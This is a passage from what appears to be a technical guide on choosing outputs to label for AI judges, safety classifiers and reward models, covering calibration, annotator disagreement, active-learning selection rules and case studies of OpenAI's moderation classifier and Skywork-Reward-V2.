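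On new data, confidence scores often rank cases well even when they are poorly calibrated. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that predict whether a safety judge's verdict is correct, using 13 datasets held out from training. The lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was about 21%, but the models ranked correct verdicts above incorrect ones well. Changed inputs can also lower a classifier's probabilities instead of making it overconfident. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, reports that the average probability for genuine self-harm texts fell from 0.81 on validation data to 0.27 on new data. The classifier still separated these texts well from others, with an AUC of 0.94, so lowering the cut-off might be enough to correct for the drop.

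The usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant fitted on labelled outputs and leaves the judge's ranking of outputs unchanged. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the label-only judge in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* from 4.3% to 1.5%. When Liu and colleagues fitted the constant on one dataset and applied it to others, the benefit was much less reliable. For model replies, WildGuard's average ECE fell only from 18.8% to 18.3%, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The labelled outputs used to fit the constant should therefore resemble those in the current pool.

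One constant also can't correct for differences between types of failure. Apollo Research compared five types on a severity scale from 1 to 10, and a single judge's average error could differ by up to about 0.9 points between types. Unwanted deletions were the easiest to score for nearly every judge, and instruction violations were the hardest for most. The reference scores came from a more elaborate set of language models that had been told which failure was present, so these differences measure agreement with that system, not with people. They are still a good reason to check calibration separately for each failure type with enough labels.

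### When annotators disagree

Most methods for choosing outputs to label assume that each output has one correct verdict and that annotators always supply it. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) examine what changes when these assumptions fail. They separate plausible differences of judgement, which they call human label variation, from annotators' mistakes. Both can occur in the same set of labels. They propose a conceptual framework and report no experiments, so teams should test its recommendations on their own data.

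With a budget of 600 labels, collecting three per output would cover only 200 outputs. It makes more sense to collect second labels for a random subset, to learn how often annotators disagree on each task. Further labels are most useful for outputs where judges contradict the existing label or where several judges all give about 0.5. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right 97% of the time. But three matching labels don't prove that an output is uncontroversial. If 70% of qualified people would call it valid, three of them would still all agree 37% of the time.

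The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. If one annotator missed an error, as in most of the disagreements about the food-ordering agent, the label needs correcting. In other cases, two annotators interpret a rule differently. For example, one might count a misquoted page number as an invented source while the other does not. Developers should then rewrite the guideline and have the affected outputs relabelled. Gruber and colleagues describe earlier work in which annotators explained their labels and then judged whether the explanations were valid. This method can help separate mistakes from reasonable differences.

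Some disagreements remain when everyone has the same facts and interprets the guideline in the same way. Developers should then record the distribution of verdicts, such as 60% "harmful" and 40% "harmless", and train the judge to predict it:

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Here q is the share of annotators who chose "harmful" and p is the judge's probability. The loss is smallest when p = q. If developers record only the majority verdict, q becomes 1 and training pushes the judge towards certainty on an output that annotators disagree about. Recording the distribution of verdicts suits questions of harm or tone better than mathematical proofs, where a split usually means someone made a mistake.

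The number of annotators also matters. Three "harmful" verdicts out of four and 75 out of 100 both give q = 0.75. If every share was equally plausible beforehand, the 95% interval for the true share is 0.28–0.95 with four verdicts and 0.66–0.82 with 100. Gruber and colleagues propose a type of label that records this uncertainty as a distribution over q. Even without adopting it, developers can store each verdict so that they can recalculate q as more arrive.

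Gruber and colleagues consider the judge's entropy unsuitable for choosing which outputs to label when people legitimately disagree. As an alternative, they describe training a model to predict how much annotators will disagree, then choosing the outputs where this prediction differs most from the judge's uncertainty. If the judge gives 0.5 and annotators would probably be unanimous, the difference is large and a label should help, whereas 0.5 is already about right if they would probably split evenly.

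## Choosing which outputs to label

The most direct way to use an uncertainty score is to have annotators label the outputs that score highest. This method is called uncertainty sampling. Developers usually work in rounds, in which they train the judge, score the pool, have annotators label a batch and then retrain. Like any selection rule, it is worth the effort only if it makes the judge more accurate than labelling the same number of randomly chosen outputs would.

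### Picking the most uncertain outputs

Two common uncertainty scores are entropy and margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. For a judge with two verdicts, both depend only on how far the probability of "valid" is from 0.5, so they rank the pool identically.

Uncertainty sampling can work well on text. Rauch and colleagues compared selection rules on ten classification tasks, with budgets of 500 to 5,000 labels spread over 20 rounds. The three strongest were two uncertainty rules, entropy and margin, and a hybrid rule called BADGE. These three beat the other rules in 62–74% of pairwise comparisons on average. But uncertainty sampling has three faults that matter for a judge.

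Uncertainty sampling can fill a batch with near-duplicates. Suppose 150 document questions in the pool ask for the total on slightly different versions of one invoice, and the judge gives each answer a probability near 0.5. A batch of 50 could then consist entirely of answers to invoice questions, although a handful of labels might have been enough for the judge to learn to grade them all. Smaller batches reduce this duplication but require more training runs.

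BADGE avoids most near-duplicates. It represents each output by the gradient of the loss in the judge's last layer, computed as if the judge's own verdict were correct. The gradient's length is proportional to 1 minus the judge's confidence, so if two outputs have equally long last-layer vectors, the gradient of one judged at 95% confidence is a ninth as long as that of one judged at 55%. BADGE then picks outputs at random, with probability proportional to the squared distance between an output's gradient and the nearest gradient already picked. A second invoice question would have almost the same gradient as the first, and therefore almost no chance of being picked.

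The second fault is a tendency to select outputs that nobody can judge, such as a truncated reply or an answer to a question whose attachment is missing. The mutual-information score from the previous section is meant to filter these out, but reading the top of the list before sending it out for labelling is an easier safeguard.

Uncertainty sampling also passes over confident errors. If the judge accepts maths answers with made-up sources at 95% confidence, and is less confident about 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs in the pool, annotators would label those 2,000 first. At 100 labels per round, they would reach the made-up sources after 20 rounds, unless retraining changed the order.

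In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning, using each model's majority answer to a maths question as the label. Performance improved at first, then collapsed as the models reinforced their own confident errors. Excluding the wrong labels kept performance stable. They then tested which wrong labels to correct on a limited budget. Correcting those that would change the training signal most gave the largest gain. Performance still collapsed when they chose labels at random or by rules based on the distribution of the model's answers.

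That ideal rule requires the true answers in advance. The practical version trains one small classifier to predict whether the majority answer is right and another to predict how much a correction would change the signal. With true labels for 20% of the questions, this version consistently did better than training without any true labels. Developers could similarly train a model to predict a judge's errors from held-out verdicts, but it could learn only from kinds of error that annotators have already found.

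### Spreading labels over the pool

Selection by spread uses distances between embeddings instead of the judge's probabilities. The core-set method follows a farthest-first rule, which labels the pool output furthest from its nearest labelled example, updates the distances and repeats. This keeps the covering radius to at most twice the smallest value possible with the same number of new labels.

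The rule's tendency to pick outliers is worst when labels are few. In an example with 600 points from Yehuda and colleagues, the first five picks are all outliers. The problem eases as the budget grows, because the rule eventually runs out of outliers. Core-set was still the weakest of the rules that Rauch and colleagues compared, with an average win rate of 15%.

ProbCover, Yehuda and colleagues' alternative, fixes the radius δ and tries to cover as much of the pool as possible. The bound on nearest-neighbour error explained earlier motivates this choice. The method has four steps:

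1. For each pool output, list the outputs within δ of it.
2. Cross off every output that an existing labelled example already covers.
3. Pick the output whose list contains the most outputs not yet crossed off.
4. Cross off everything on that list, then return to step 3.

Suppose candidate A covers outputs 1 to 4, B covers 3 to 5, and C covers 5 and 6. The rule picks A first because it covers the most outputs. B would then add only output 5, while C would add 5 and 6, so the rule picks C second. Together, A and C cover all six outputs. Ranking the candidates once by how many outputs each covers would have selected A and B and missed output 6.

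Picking one output at a time doesn't always give the best set. If A covered outputs 2 to 5, B covered 1 to 3 and C covered 4 to 6, the rule would start with A and cover five outputs with two labels, while B and C together would cover all six. But the rule's coverage is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible for the same number of labels.

Bae and colleagues replace the sharp cut-off at δ with the partial credit described earlier, and call the resulting rule MaxHerding. Each pool output has a current credit, which is its similarity to the nearest labelled example. A candidate's value is the average amount by which labelling it would raise these credits. Take two candidates, D and E, and four other outputs:

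| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current credit | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Similarity to D | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Similarity to E | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

D is more similar to these outputs on average, but existing labels already account for much of that similarity, so MaxHerding picks E. The credits become 0.90, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. The 63% guarantee applies here too. For a pool of 10,000, the method needs 100 million pairwise similarities, which fit in the memory of an ordinary computer.

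The two rules can pick different points. In an example from Bae and colleagues, 80% of the pool lies in one cluster and 20% in another, and one point in the middle of the large cluster is already labelled. MaxHerding next picks the middle of the small cluster, while ProbCover picks a point in the large cluster just outside the labelled point's radius.

The evidence for both methods comes from image classification with very few labels. Yehuda and colleagues used budgets on the order of the number of classes, which would be a handful of labels for a judge with two verdicts. Rauch and colleagues tested a related method on text, TypiClust, which divides the pool into clusters and picks an output from a dense part of each. TypiClust was the best way to choose the first 250–300 examples to label, and its advantage lasted beyond 500 on a task with 77 kinds of banking question. It was barely better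 than random sampling on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Most of TypiClust's early advantage also disappeared within five to ten further rounds of selection.

QNLI is closer to a judge's work than sorting banking questions by topic is, so these results suggest modest gains for judges. Choosing for spread also ignores where the judge makes mistakes. In the invented example, half the pool is maths outputs, which the judge already labels correctly 92% of the time.

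### Rules that combine criteria

A simple way to combine the two approaches is to filter by uncertainty and then spread the labels across clusters. Developers could take the 1,000 most uncertain outputs in the pool, group their embeddings into 50 clusters and label the most uncertain output in each. The 150 invoice questions would then probably get one or two labels instead of 50. Clustering the whole pool first would spread the labels more widely, but some would go to clusters where the judge is already confident.

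#### Quotas per stratum

Developers who know which categories matter can reserve places in each batch for them. The invented labelled set has 30 document answers and needs 70 more to reach the threshold of 100. Document answers make up 20% of the pool, so random sampling would take about 350 labels to find 70 of them. Equal quotas for the three tasks would take 210 labels, and labelling only document questions would take 70.

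*Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL* (Pourhabib, 2026) tested whether a sophisticated rule adds anything to quotas. The task was to choose questions for experts to translate into SQL, a database query language. Some of these translations were then used as examples in a language model's prompt. The data contained 477 company questions in seven subject domains, and selection started from five examples in the largest domain.

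Pourhabib's full method picks questions in batches of five, with at most one per domain while enough domains remain. Within a domain, it picks the question expected to be most informative, after penalising questions whose labels are likely to be unreliable. The table compares its results with those of simpler rules, averaged over ten runs. A domain counts as covered if some example in the collection matches at least half of the clauses in the correct query for at least one of its test questions. The score is the average match on test questions outside the starting domain.

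| Selection rule | Examples needed to cover six domains | Score with 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 0.452 |
| Farthest-first | 15 | 0.496 |
| Quotas, random within each domain | 10 | 0.590 |
| Quotas, farthest-first within each domain | 10 | 0.582 |
| Full method | 10 | 0.571 |

The full method's advantage came entirely from its quotas. With 50 examples, the full method and quotas with random picks both scored 0.690, compared with 0.634 for farthest-first. The penalty for unreliable labels made no measurable difference. Without quotas, the information-based rule chose most of its examples from the domain that already dominated the pool.

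With 50 examples, a language model also wrote SQL that scored about the same under the full method (0.543) as under quotas with random picks (0.545). Random sampling scored 0.514, but something besides the selection rule probably differed, because the runs with quotas scored about 0.41 and the others about 0.45 when all had only the five starting examples. This test also used only 20 questions from two domains.

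Examples in a prompt may not behave like training examples for a judge, and the study's domains were known in advance. Developers can set quotas for the task, language or model version of an unlabelled output, but not for its error type, which is unknown before labelling. Still, the study is a good reason to try picking outputs at random within quotas before building a more elaborate method.

#### Similarity to known failures

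For rare error types, developers can search for outputs that resemble the few examples they have. SIMILAR, a family of selection methods that Kothawade, Beck, Killamsetty and Iyer published in 2021, does this without concentrating on a single example. One of its scores for a set S of selected outputs and a set F of known failures is

score(S) = Σ_f max_s sim(f, s) + η × Σ_s max_f sim(f, s)

The first sum is high when every known failure has a close match among the selected outputs. The second is high when every selected output resembles some known failure, and η sets the balance between them. With η = 1, two known failures and three candidates, the rule works like this:

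| Candidate | Similarity to failure 1 | Similarity to failure 2 | Gain as first pick | Gain after X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.00 | |
| Y | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 0.85 |
| Z | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 1.20 |

The rule picks X and then Z, so both failures have a match. A search for the outputs most similar to any known failure would pick X and Y.

Kothawade and colleagues report improvements of roughly 5% to 18% over earlier selection methods on rare classes, but these results come from image datasets, where members of a class tend to look alike. Text embeddings often group answers by topic rather than by error, so embedding a critique of each output, as described earlier, might work better. Annotators should also label the valid answers found this way, because the judge needs them to contrast with the errors.

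### Choosing comparisons for a reward model

A reward model learns from pairs of responses, so developers have to choose which pairs people should compare. As in the Bayesian last layer described earlier, let θ be the last layer's weights and x the difference between two responses' feature vectors. The model then gives

p = P(first response preferred) = σ(x·θ)

Fisher information measures how much we can learn about θ from the label on one comparison. It equals p(1 − p) x xᵀ. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the two responses seem equally good, and x xᵀ is large when their features differ a lot.

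Adding up the information from all labelled comparisons gives a matrix M, which is the Bayesian layer's V⁻¹ without the term for prior beliefs. A D-optimal rule picks the comparison that most increases the determinant of M, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights. A new comparison multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) × xᵀM⁻¹x

Suppose a model has two features and the existing labels contain much more information about the first (M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere):

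| Difference in features | p | p(1 − p) | xᵀM⁻¹x | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.0225 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0026 | 0.00065 |

Uncertainty sampling would choose the first or third comparison. The D-optimal rule chooses the second, although the model is already 90% sure of the answer, because the existing labels provide little information about the second feature. Labelling the third comparison would add the least information, since its two responses are nearly identical.

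Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, apply this approach to the last layer of a neural reward model. They argue that good comparisons explore the feature space and pair responses whose rewards differ moderately. They report better results than with other selection rules on several open language models and datasets, and further improvement from comparing responses to different prompts. A later test that included one of their rules is described below.

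#### Aiming at unsettled preferences

A D-optimal rule may spend labels on a comparison whose direction is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead choose the comparison with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated score difference|

If this is negative, the confidence interval excludes zero and the preferred response is settled. For example:

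| Comparison | Estimated difference | Margin of error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A rule based only on the margin of error picks comparison 1, and uncertainty sampling picks comparison 3. Zhao and Jun's rule picks comparison 2, where labelling can remove the most remaining doubt.

They prove that the saving can be large in a simple case with d unrelated comparisons, where one has a small true difference ε and the rest are clear-cut. A rule based only on the margin of error needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 20 and ε = 0.1, these expressions are 2,000 and 120, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The calculation assumes that developers can ask for the same comparison many times and get independent answers.

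Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless replies. They kept a small language model fixed, trained only a linear layer on its embeddings and chose 50 comparisons per round. The five baselines were random sampling, uncertainty sampling, a D-optimal rule, a rule based on the margin of error alone, and selective sampling, which goes through the comparisons in random order and takes the first unsettled one. Over 50 runs, the new rule had the highest average accuracy on held-out comparisons. The D-optimal rule did well early and then levelled off, and uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up.

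Each trained reward model also picked the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts. Two independent reward models scored the picks, and the new rule scored higher than every baseline at all three labelling budgets, though some confidence intervals for the gains included zero. The gain over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones.

On synthetic data, uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other rule. The pool contained 40 close comparisons that were very similar to one another and 60 easy ones that varied widely. Uncertainty sampling kept choosing the 40 close ones, the same fault as in the batch of invoice questions, so the estimates for many of the others remained imprecise.

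Resolving every close comparison may not be worthwhile, because ranking two almost equally good responses in the wrong order usually does little harm. People are also most likely to disagree on these comparisons.

#### Using a biased judge as an annotator

Developers can supplement human labels with cheap verdicts from existing language-model judges, but these judges have biases. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, estimate the judge's bias and the human reward together, then choose comparisons that help to tell them apart. With one reward parameter and one bias parameter, the useful information is

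A − C²/D

A is the apparent information about the reward, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how much they overlap. A batch with A = 10, D = 5 and C = 6 leaves 2.8 units of useful information. A second batch with A = 8, D = 5 and C = 2 leaves 7.2, so it is the better choice despite its lower apparent information. The full rule also gives more weight to errors in the reward that would change the behaviour of a model trained on that reward.

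Du and colleagues tested the rule on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' replies. They used 17 judges and 15 budgets, each combining 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 judge verdicts. Regret measures how far a model optimised for the learned reward would differ from one optimised for a reference reward fitted to human preferences.

| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
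|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Highest entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Shen, Sun and Ton's rule | 2.46 | 58.19% |
| Du and colleagues' rule | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Choosing outputs by entropy was worse than adding no labels. The other rules cut regret by about half or more compared with random sampling, but their accuracy was within 0.05 percentage points of random sampling's. The choice of rule therefore hardly mattered for predicting which reply a person would prefer. It may matter more for a reward model used in training, if regret is a good guide to performance there.

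The method also relies on earlier data that the budgets leave out. Du and colleagues used 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge verdicts to learn how the judges' biases vary. In their simulations, a version of the rule that ignored bias did better when there was little of this data. A team with only a few hundred human labels should probably use a D-optimal rule.

### When random sampling does as well

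Uncertainty sampling's failures are best documented for very small labelling budgets. Bae and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did worse than random sampling with about ten labels per class, because the model was too inaccurate for its uncertainty to be informative. For a judge with two verdicts, that is only about 20 labels. However, a judge can have 600 labels overall and still have too few for one task. The invented judge has only ten invalid document answers in its training set, so its uncertainty about document questions may be a poor guide to which outputs to label.

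A poor embedding mainly hurts the rules that depend on distance. In Rauch and colleagues' tests, TypiClust and BADGE generally gained more from better embedding models, while margin sampling was fairly robust. Margin sampling was most often the best rule on simple topic classification, but BADGE and entropy did better on harder tasks such as MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

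Core-set and uncertainty sampling both waste labels on outliers. Removing empty, truncated and garbled outputs from the pool beforehand helps, unless the judge will have to assess such outputs once deployed.

The benefit of selection may also disappear when developers change the judge. Labelled sets often stay in use longer than the judges used to build them. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2019), Lowell, Lipton and Wallace used one model to choose text examples for labelling and then trained a different model on them. The second model did not consistently do better than it would have with randomly chosen examples. The newer studies by Rauch, Zhao and Du and their colleagues don't settle whether the problem persists, because each used the same fixed embeddings to choose the examples and to train the final model. Quotas by task don't depend on any judge's uncertainty,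 so their benefit seems more likely to remain when the model changes.

### A selection procedure

Developers should first remove junk and near-duplicates from the pool and set aside the random audit sample. They can then divide each batch among several rules, according to what they know about each part of the pool:

| Condition | Rule |
|---|---|
| A task or other visible category is below its threshold | Quota, with random picks inside the category |
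| The judge has few labels of any kind, and neighbours in the embedding tend to share a verdict | MaxHerding or TypiClust |
| The judge has hundreds of labels for the task, and its uncertain verdicts are wrong much more often than its confident ones | Uncertainty sampling with one pick per cluster, or BADGE |
| Annotators have found a few examples of a rare failure | Similarity to those examples, as in SIMILAR |
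| The labels are preferences for a reward model | A D-optimal rule, or Zhao and Jun's rule if the direction of each preference matters most |
| Biased judges supply many of the labels, and plenty of earlier outputs have both human and judge verdicts | Du and colleagues' rule |
| A different model will train on the labels, or none of the conditions above holds | Random sampling, with quotas where categories are known |

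The third condition is easy to check on held-out outputs. If the least confident fifth of the judge's verdicts contains only about a fifth of its errors, choosing outputs by the judge's uncertainty finds errors no better than choosing at random.

For the invented judge, a batch of 200 labels might consist of:

- 70 document answers drawn at random, to bring that task up to its threshold of 100
- 50 outputs similar to the four known invented sources, mostly from maths and code, where the labelled set has none
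- 40 maths and code outputs on which the judge is uncertain, each from a different cluster
- 40 outputs drawn at random from the whole pool

At the rate seen so far (4 in 30), the 70 document answers should contain about nine invented sources, although plausible rates give anywhere from 3 to 22. The last 40 outputs are meant to catch confident errors that the other rules would miss. A kind of output that makes up 1% of the pool has a 33% chance of appearing among them, and an 87% chance of appearing in five such batches.

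After each batch, developers retrain the judge, recompute the counts and distances, and decide again how to divide the next batch. They should also record which rule they used to choose each output. The deliberately selected outputs over-represent rare and difficult cases, so error rates calculated from them without correction would not be accurate for the whole pool.

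## Two complete labelling programmes: content moderation and reward modelling

OpenAI used a similar mix of selection rules to train a content-moderation classifier in the GPT-3 period (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*). The classifier scores a text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It also separately scores the most severe forms of the first three: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence.

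Some of these categories are very rare. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

### How OpenAI chose texts to label

Each round started with a large random draw from production traffic. The current classifier scored every text, and OpenAI then picked texts in three ways:

- The random stream took texts whatever their score.
- The high-score stream took random texts from those that scored above a threshold in some category.
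- The uncertainty stream took texts whose score in some category was closest to 0.5.

The high-score stream supplies many violations, but only of kinds the classifier already flags. The random stream is meant to catch confident errors, as in the invented judge's batch. Random labels also help measure the classifier's performance. *Tradeoffs in Sampling and Search for Early-Stage Interactive Text Classification* uses simulated labelling sessions to show a trade-off between improving a classifier and getting an unbiased estimate of its performance.

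OpenAI then pooled the three streams and reweighted them by metadata, giving each group a weight proportional to the square root of its number of texts. Markov and colleagues don't name the metadata, but suppose it were language and the pool contained 9,000 English texts, 900 Spanish and 100 Thai. The square roots are about 95, 30 and 10, so the shares would change from 90%, 9% and 1% to about 70%, 22% and 7%. The reweighting also applies to the random stream, so developers who want to estimate error rates from that stream need to record the weights.

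### Finding more violations and training a better classifier

To test the method, Markov and colleagues ran the same procedure once with their selection rules and once with random sampling. Both runs started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they trained a classifier, used it to score 500,000 production texts, chose about 2,000 of them for labelling and added these to the training set. The table shows the share of chosen texts in each category, and a text can belong to more than one.

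| Category | Random sampling | OpenAI's selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Any of these | 3.4% | 40% | 12 |

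The ratios for the rarest categories are imprecise. If the percentages describe the roughly 6,000 labels each run added, random sampling found about two hateful threats and selection found about 40. With counts that small, the true ratio could be as low as 5.

Annotators can find more violations without improving the classifier. If they read only texts that scored above 0.99, most would probably be violations, but the classifier already flags those texts and would learn little from them. The more important comparison is therefore accuracy on the same validation set of about 5,500 production texts. Markov and colleagues measured accuracy by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the share of flagged texts that are real violations, averaged as the threshold is lowered to catch more violations. A perfect classifier scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the category's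 share of the validation set.

Selection improved AUPRC more than random sampling did in all eight categories. Markov and colleagues plot the results for each category but don't list the values, and they describe the gain as up to tenfold for rare categories. Since AUPRC can't exceed 1, a tenfold gain must start from 0.1 or less, so a category with a gain that large may still have ended up with a weak classifier.

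The rare categories are also hard to measure. If the validation set was a random sample of traffic, it contained only about five self-harm texts and two hateful threats. With one run of each method, chance could account for much of the difference in those categories. The overall result is more convincing because the difference went the same way in all eight categories. The experiment tested the three streams and the reweighting together, so it can't show which of them produced the improvement.

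### Checking labels in rare categories

High agreement between annotators and auditors means little when violations are rare, as with the relevance judgments described earlier. For each category, OpenAI's auditors therefore checked 10 texts labelled undesired and 10 that the classifier scored above 50%, and calculated the annotators' F1 score. This check is much better, but it misses violations that the annotator marked safe and the classifier scored low, so it probably overstates the share of violations that annotators catch.

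To find wrong labels in the training set, OpenAI split the set in two, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other half. Auditors read a random sample of the texts where the classifier and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, annotators relabelled every text where the classifier and the label disagreed.

### Synthetic examples

Selection works only if traffic contains enough examples of a category and the classifier is good enough to find some of them. For self-harm and graphic violence, OpenAI had few public examples to start from, so it had GPT-3 write some. Each prompt was a template filled with random details, such as the narrator, the type of text and a word to include. The self-harm prompt also told GPT-3 to avoid the phrase "self-harm", which should make it harder for the classifier to rely on that phrase. Simulations in *Tradeoffs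 in Sampling and Search for Early-Stage Interactive Text Classification* suggest that using text search to find positive examples can also get a classifier started without harming its performance on other texts, particularly when positives are rare.

Some subcategories still had very few violations after several rounds of selection. For these, OpenAI gave a language model real examples to imitate and sent the results to annotators.

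The classifier also needed more safe examples. An early version confidently classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. To correct such errors, OpenAI wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it safe. With these examples, neither the insult nor the name of a group is enough on its own to predict the label.

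Markov and colleagues looked for similar problems by deleting words from training texts as long as the classifier's score stayed above 0.8. The average text shrank from 722 characters to 16, leaving the words the classifier relied on most. They estimate that about 97% of these fragments were unsafe. People labelled the rest, and OpenAI added them to the training set. The classifier wrongly flagged the phrase "all immigrants", for example, perhaps because 17 of the 21 training texts containing it were hateful.

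In a separate experiment, Markov and colleagues measured the effect of adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples to about 90,000 public ones, and then of adding 60,000 labelled production texts. Each value is the average AUPRC of three training runs:

| Category | Public data | Synthetic examples added | Production labels also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
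| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |

The synthetic examples helped in seven categories, most with hate, hateful threats and sexual content involving minors. But the classifier got worse at detecting graphic violence and barely improved at detecting self-harm. Production labels gave a larger gain than synthetic examples in every category except sexual content involving minors. The experiment has no control that adds 69,000 examples of another kind, so part of the gain from synthetic examples could come from having more data.

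Adding a lot of unchecked synthetic text made the classifier worse. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many examples as their labelled set contained and took each label from the prompt. If the prompt asked for a hateful text, the result was labelled hateful whatever the model had written. They suspect that wrong labels caused the decline, and note that many studies reporting benefits from such data started with only a handful of real labels. The unchecked set was also much larger than the curated one, so its size may have contributed. Developers should have people check synthetic examples and add them in stages, testing the classifier on real outputs each time.

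Unlabelled traffic can also help. Markov and colleagues used 100,000 unlabelled production texts for domain adversarial training. In this method, a second network learns to distinguish public from production texts by the classifier's internal vectors, and the training penalises vectors that make this easy. With public labels alone, the method raised AUPRC for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281. With synthetic examples included, it raised AUPRC for graphic violence from 0.093 to 0.507, above the 0.443 that ordinary training reached even with production labels. It also lowered AUPRC for hate from 0.551 to 0.476, and its benefits mostly shrank once the training set included production labels. The method is most useful early on, when a team has plenty of traffic but has labelled little of it.

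### Skywork's error-driven loop

OpenAI started with few labels from its own traffic, whereas Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started with millions of labels they couldn't trust. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, and over 99% of these had prompts or responses written by language models. In an early test, adding 12 million pairs with their original verdicts to a much smaller starting set did not improve the reward model.

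They began by having language models describe each pair with five attributes: its task category, how objective the preference is, how controversial it is, what a good response needs, and a guideline for judging that particular pair. They then ran eight rounds of the following loop, covering fewer than a million pairs in total:

1. Train a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, and keep the version that is most accurate on a separate set of human-verified pairs.
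2. Run this version on the human-verified pairs and record p, the probability it gives to the correct verdict.
3. For each human-verified pair, embed the conversation together with its attributes and retrieve the k most similar unverified pairs.
4. For each retrieved pair, find similar human-verified pairs and put them in a labelling prompt as examples. Several language models each give a verdict several times, and the final label combines these votes.
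5. Add the new labels to the training set and any new human verdicts to the human-verified set.

The number of pairs retrieved in step 3 is

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

If the reward model gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.4, it has made an error and the rule retrieves 8 pairs. At 0.6, the formula gives 3.2, which rounds up to 4. At 0.9, it gives 0.8, which rounds up to 1. The number of pairs drops from 8 to 4 just above 0.5, and the rule retrieves one pair even when the model is confident and correct.

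The rule depends heavily on the mix of human-verified examples. Consider applying it to the invented judge, with its 600 labelled outputs in place of the human-verified pairs. The judge made about 34 errors in maths, 22 in code and 12 in document questions. Suppose it gave a probability of 0.9 to every correct verdict, each retrieved output came from the same task, and none appeared twice:

| | Maths | Code | Document questions |
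|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved because of errors | 272 | 176 | 96 |
| Retrieved because of correct verdicts | 386 | 128 | 18 |
| Share of all retrieved | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Share of comparison pool | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Document questions make up 11% of the retrieved outputs, more than their 5% share of the labelled set but still well below their share of the pool. A kind of output with no labelled examples would trigger no retrieval. Developers who use this rule should therefore combine it with quotas by task.

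The search also tends to match topics rather than errors, a problem with text embeddings described earlier. Liu and colleagues embed the conversation and the attributes, so the responses affect the search only through attributes that describe them.

### The human-verified set

Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the verified set over about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 verdicts a week. That implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 verdicts, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. Annotators could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide. This probably made the verdicts more reliable, but it also left the loop with few contested pairs from which to detect errors.

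Liu and colleagues use the same human-verified pairs to select which version of the reward model to keep, to decide which new pairs to retrieve, and as examples in the labelling prompts. After eight rounds, accuracy on these pairs would be a poor estimate of accuracy on new ones, so a separate test set is necessary. They report results on seven public benchmarks instead, after removing training pairs that shared a 13-token sequence with a benchmark prompt.

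### Extending the labels to millions of pairs

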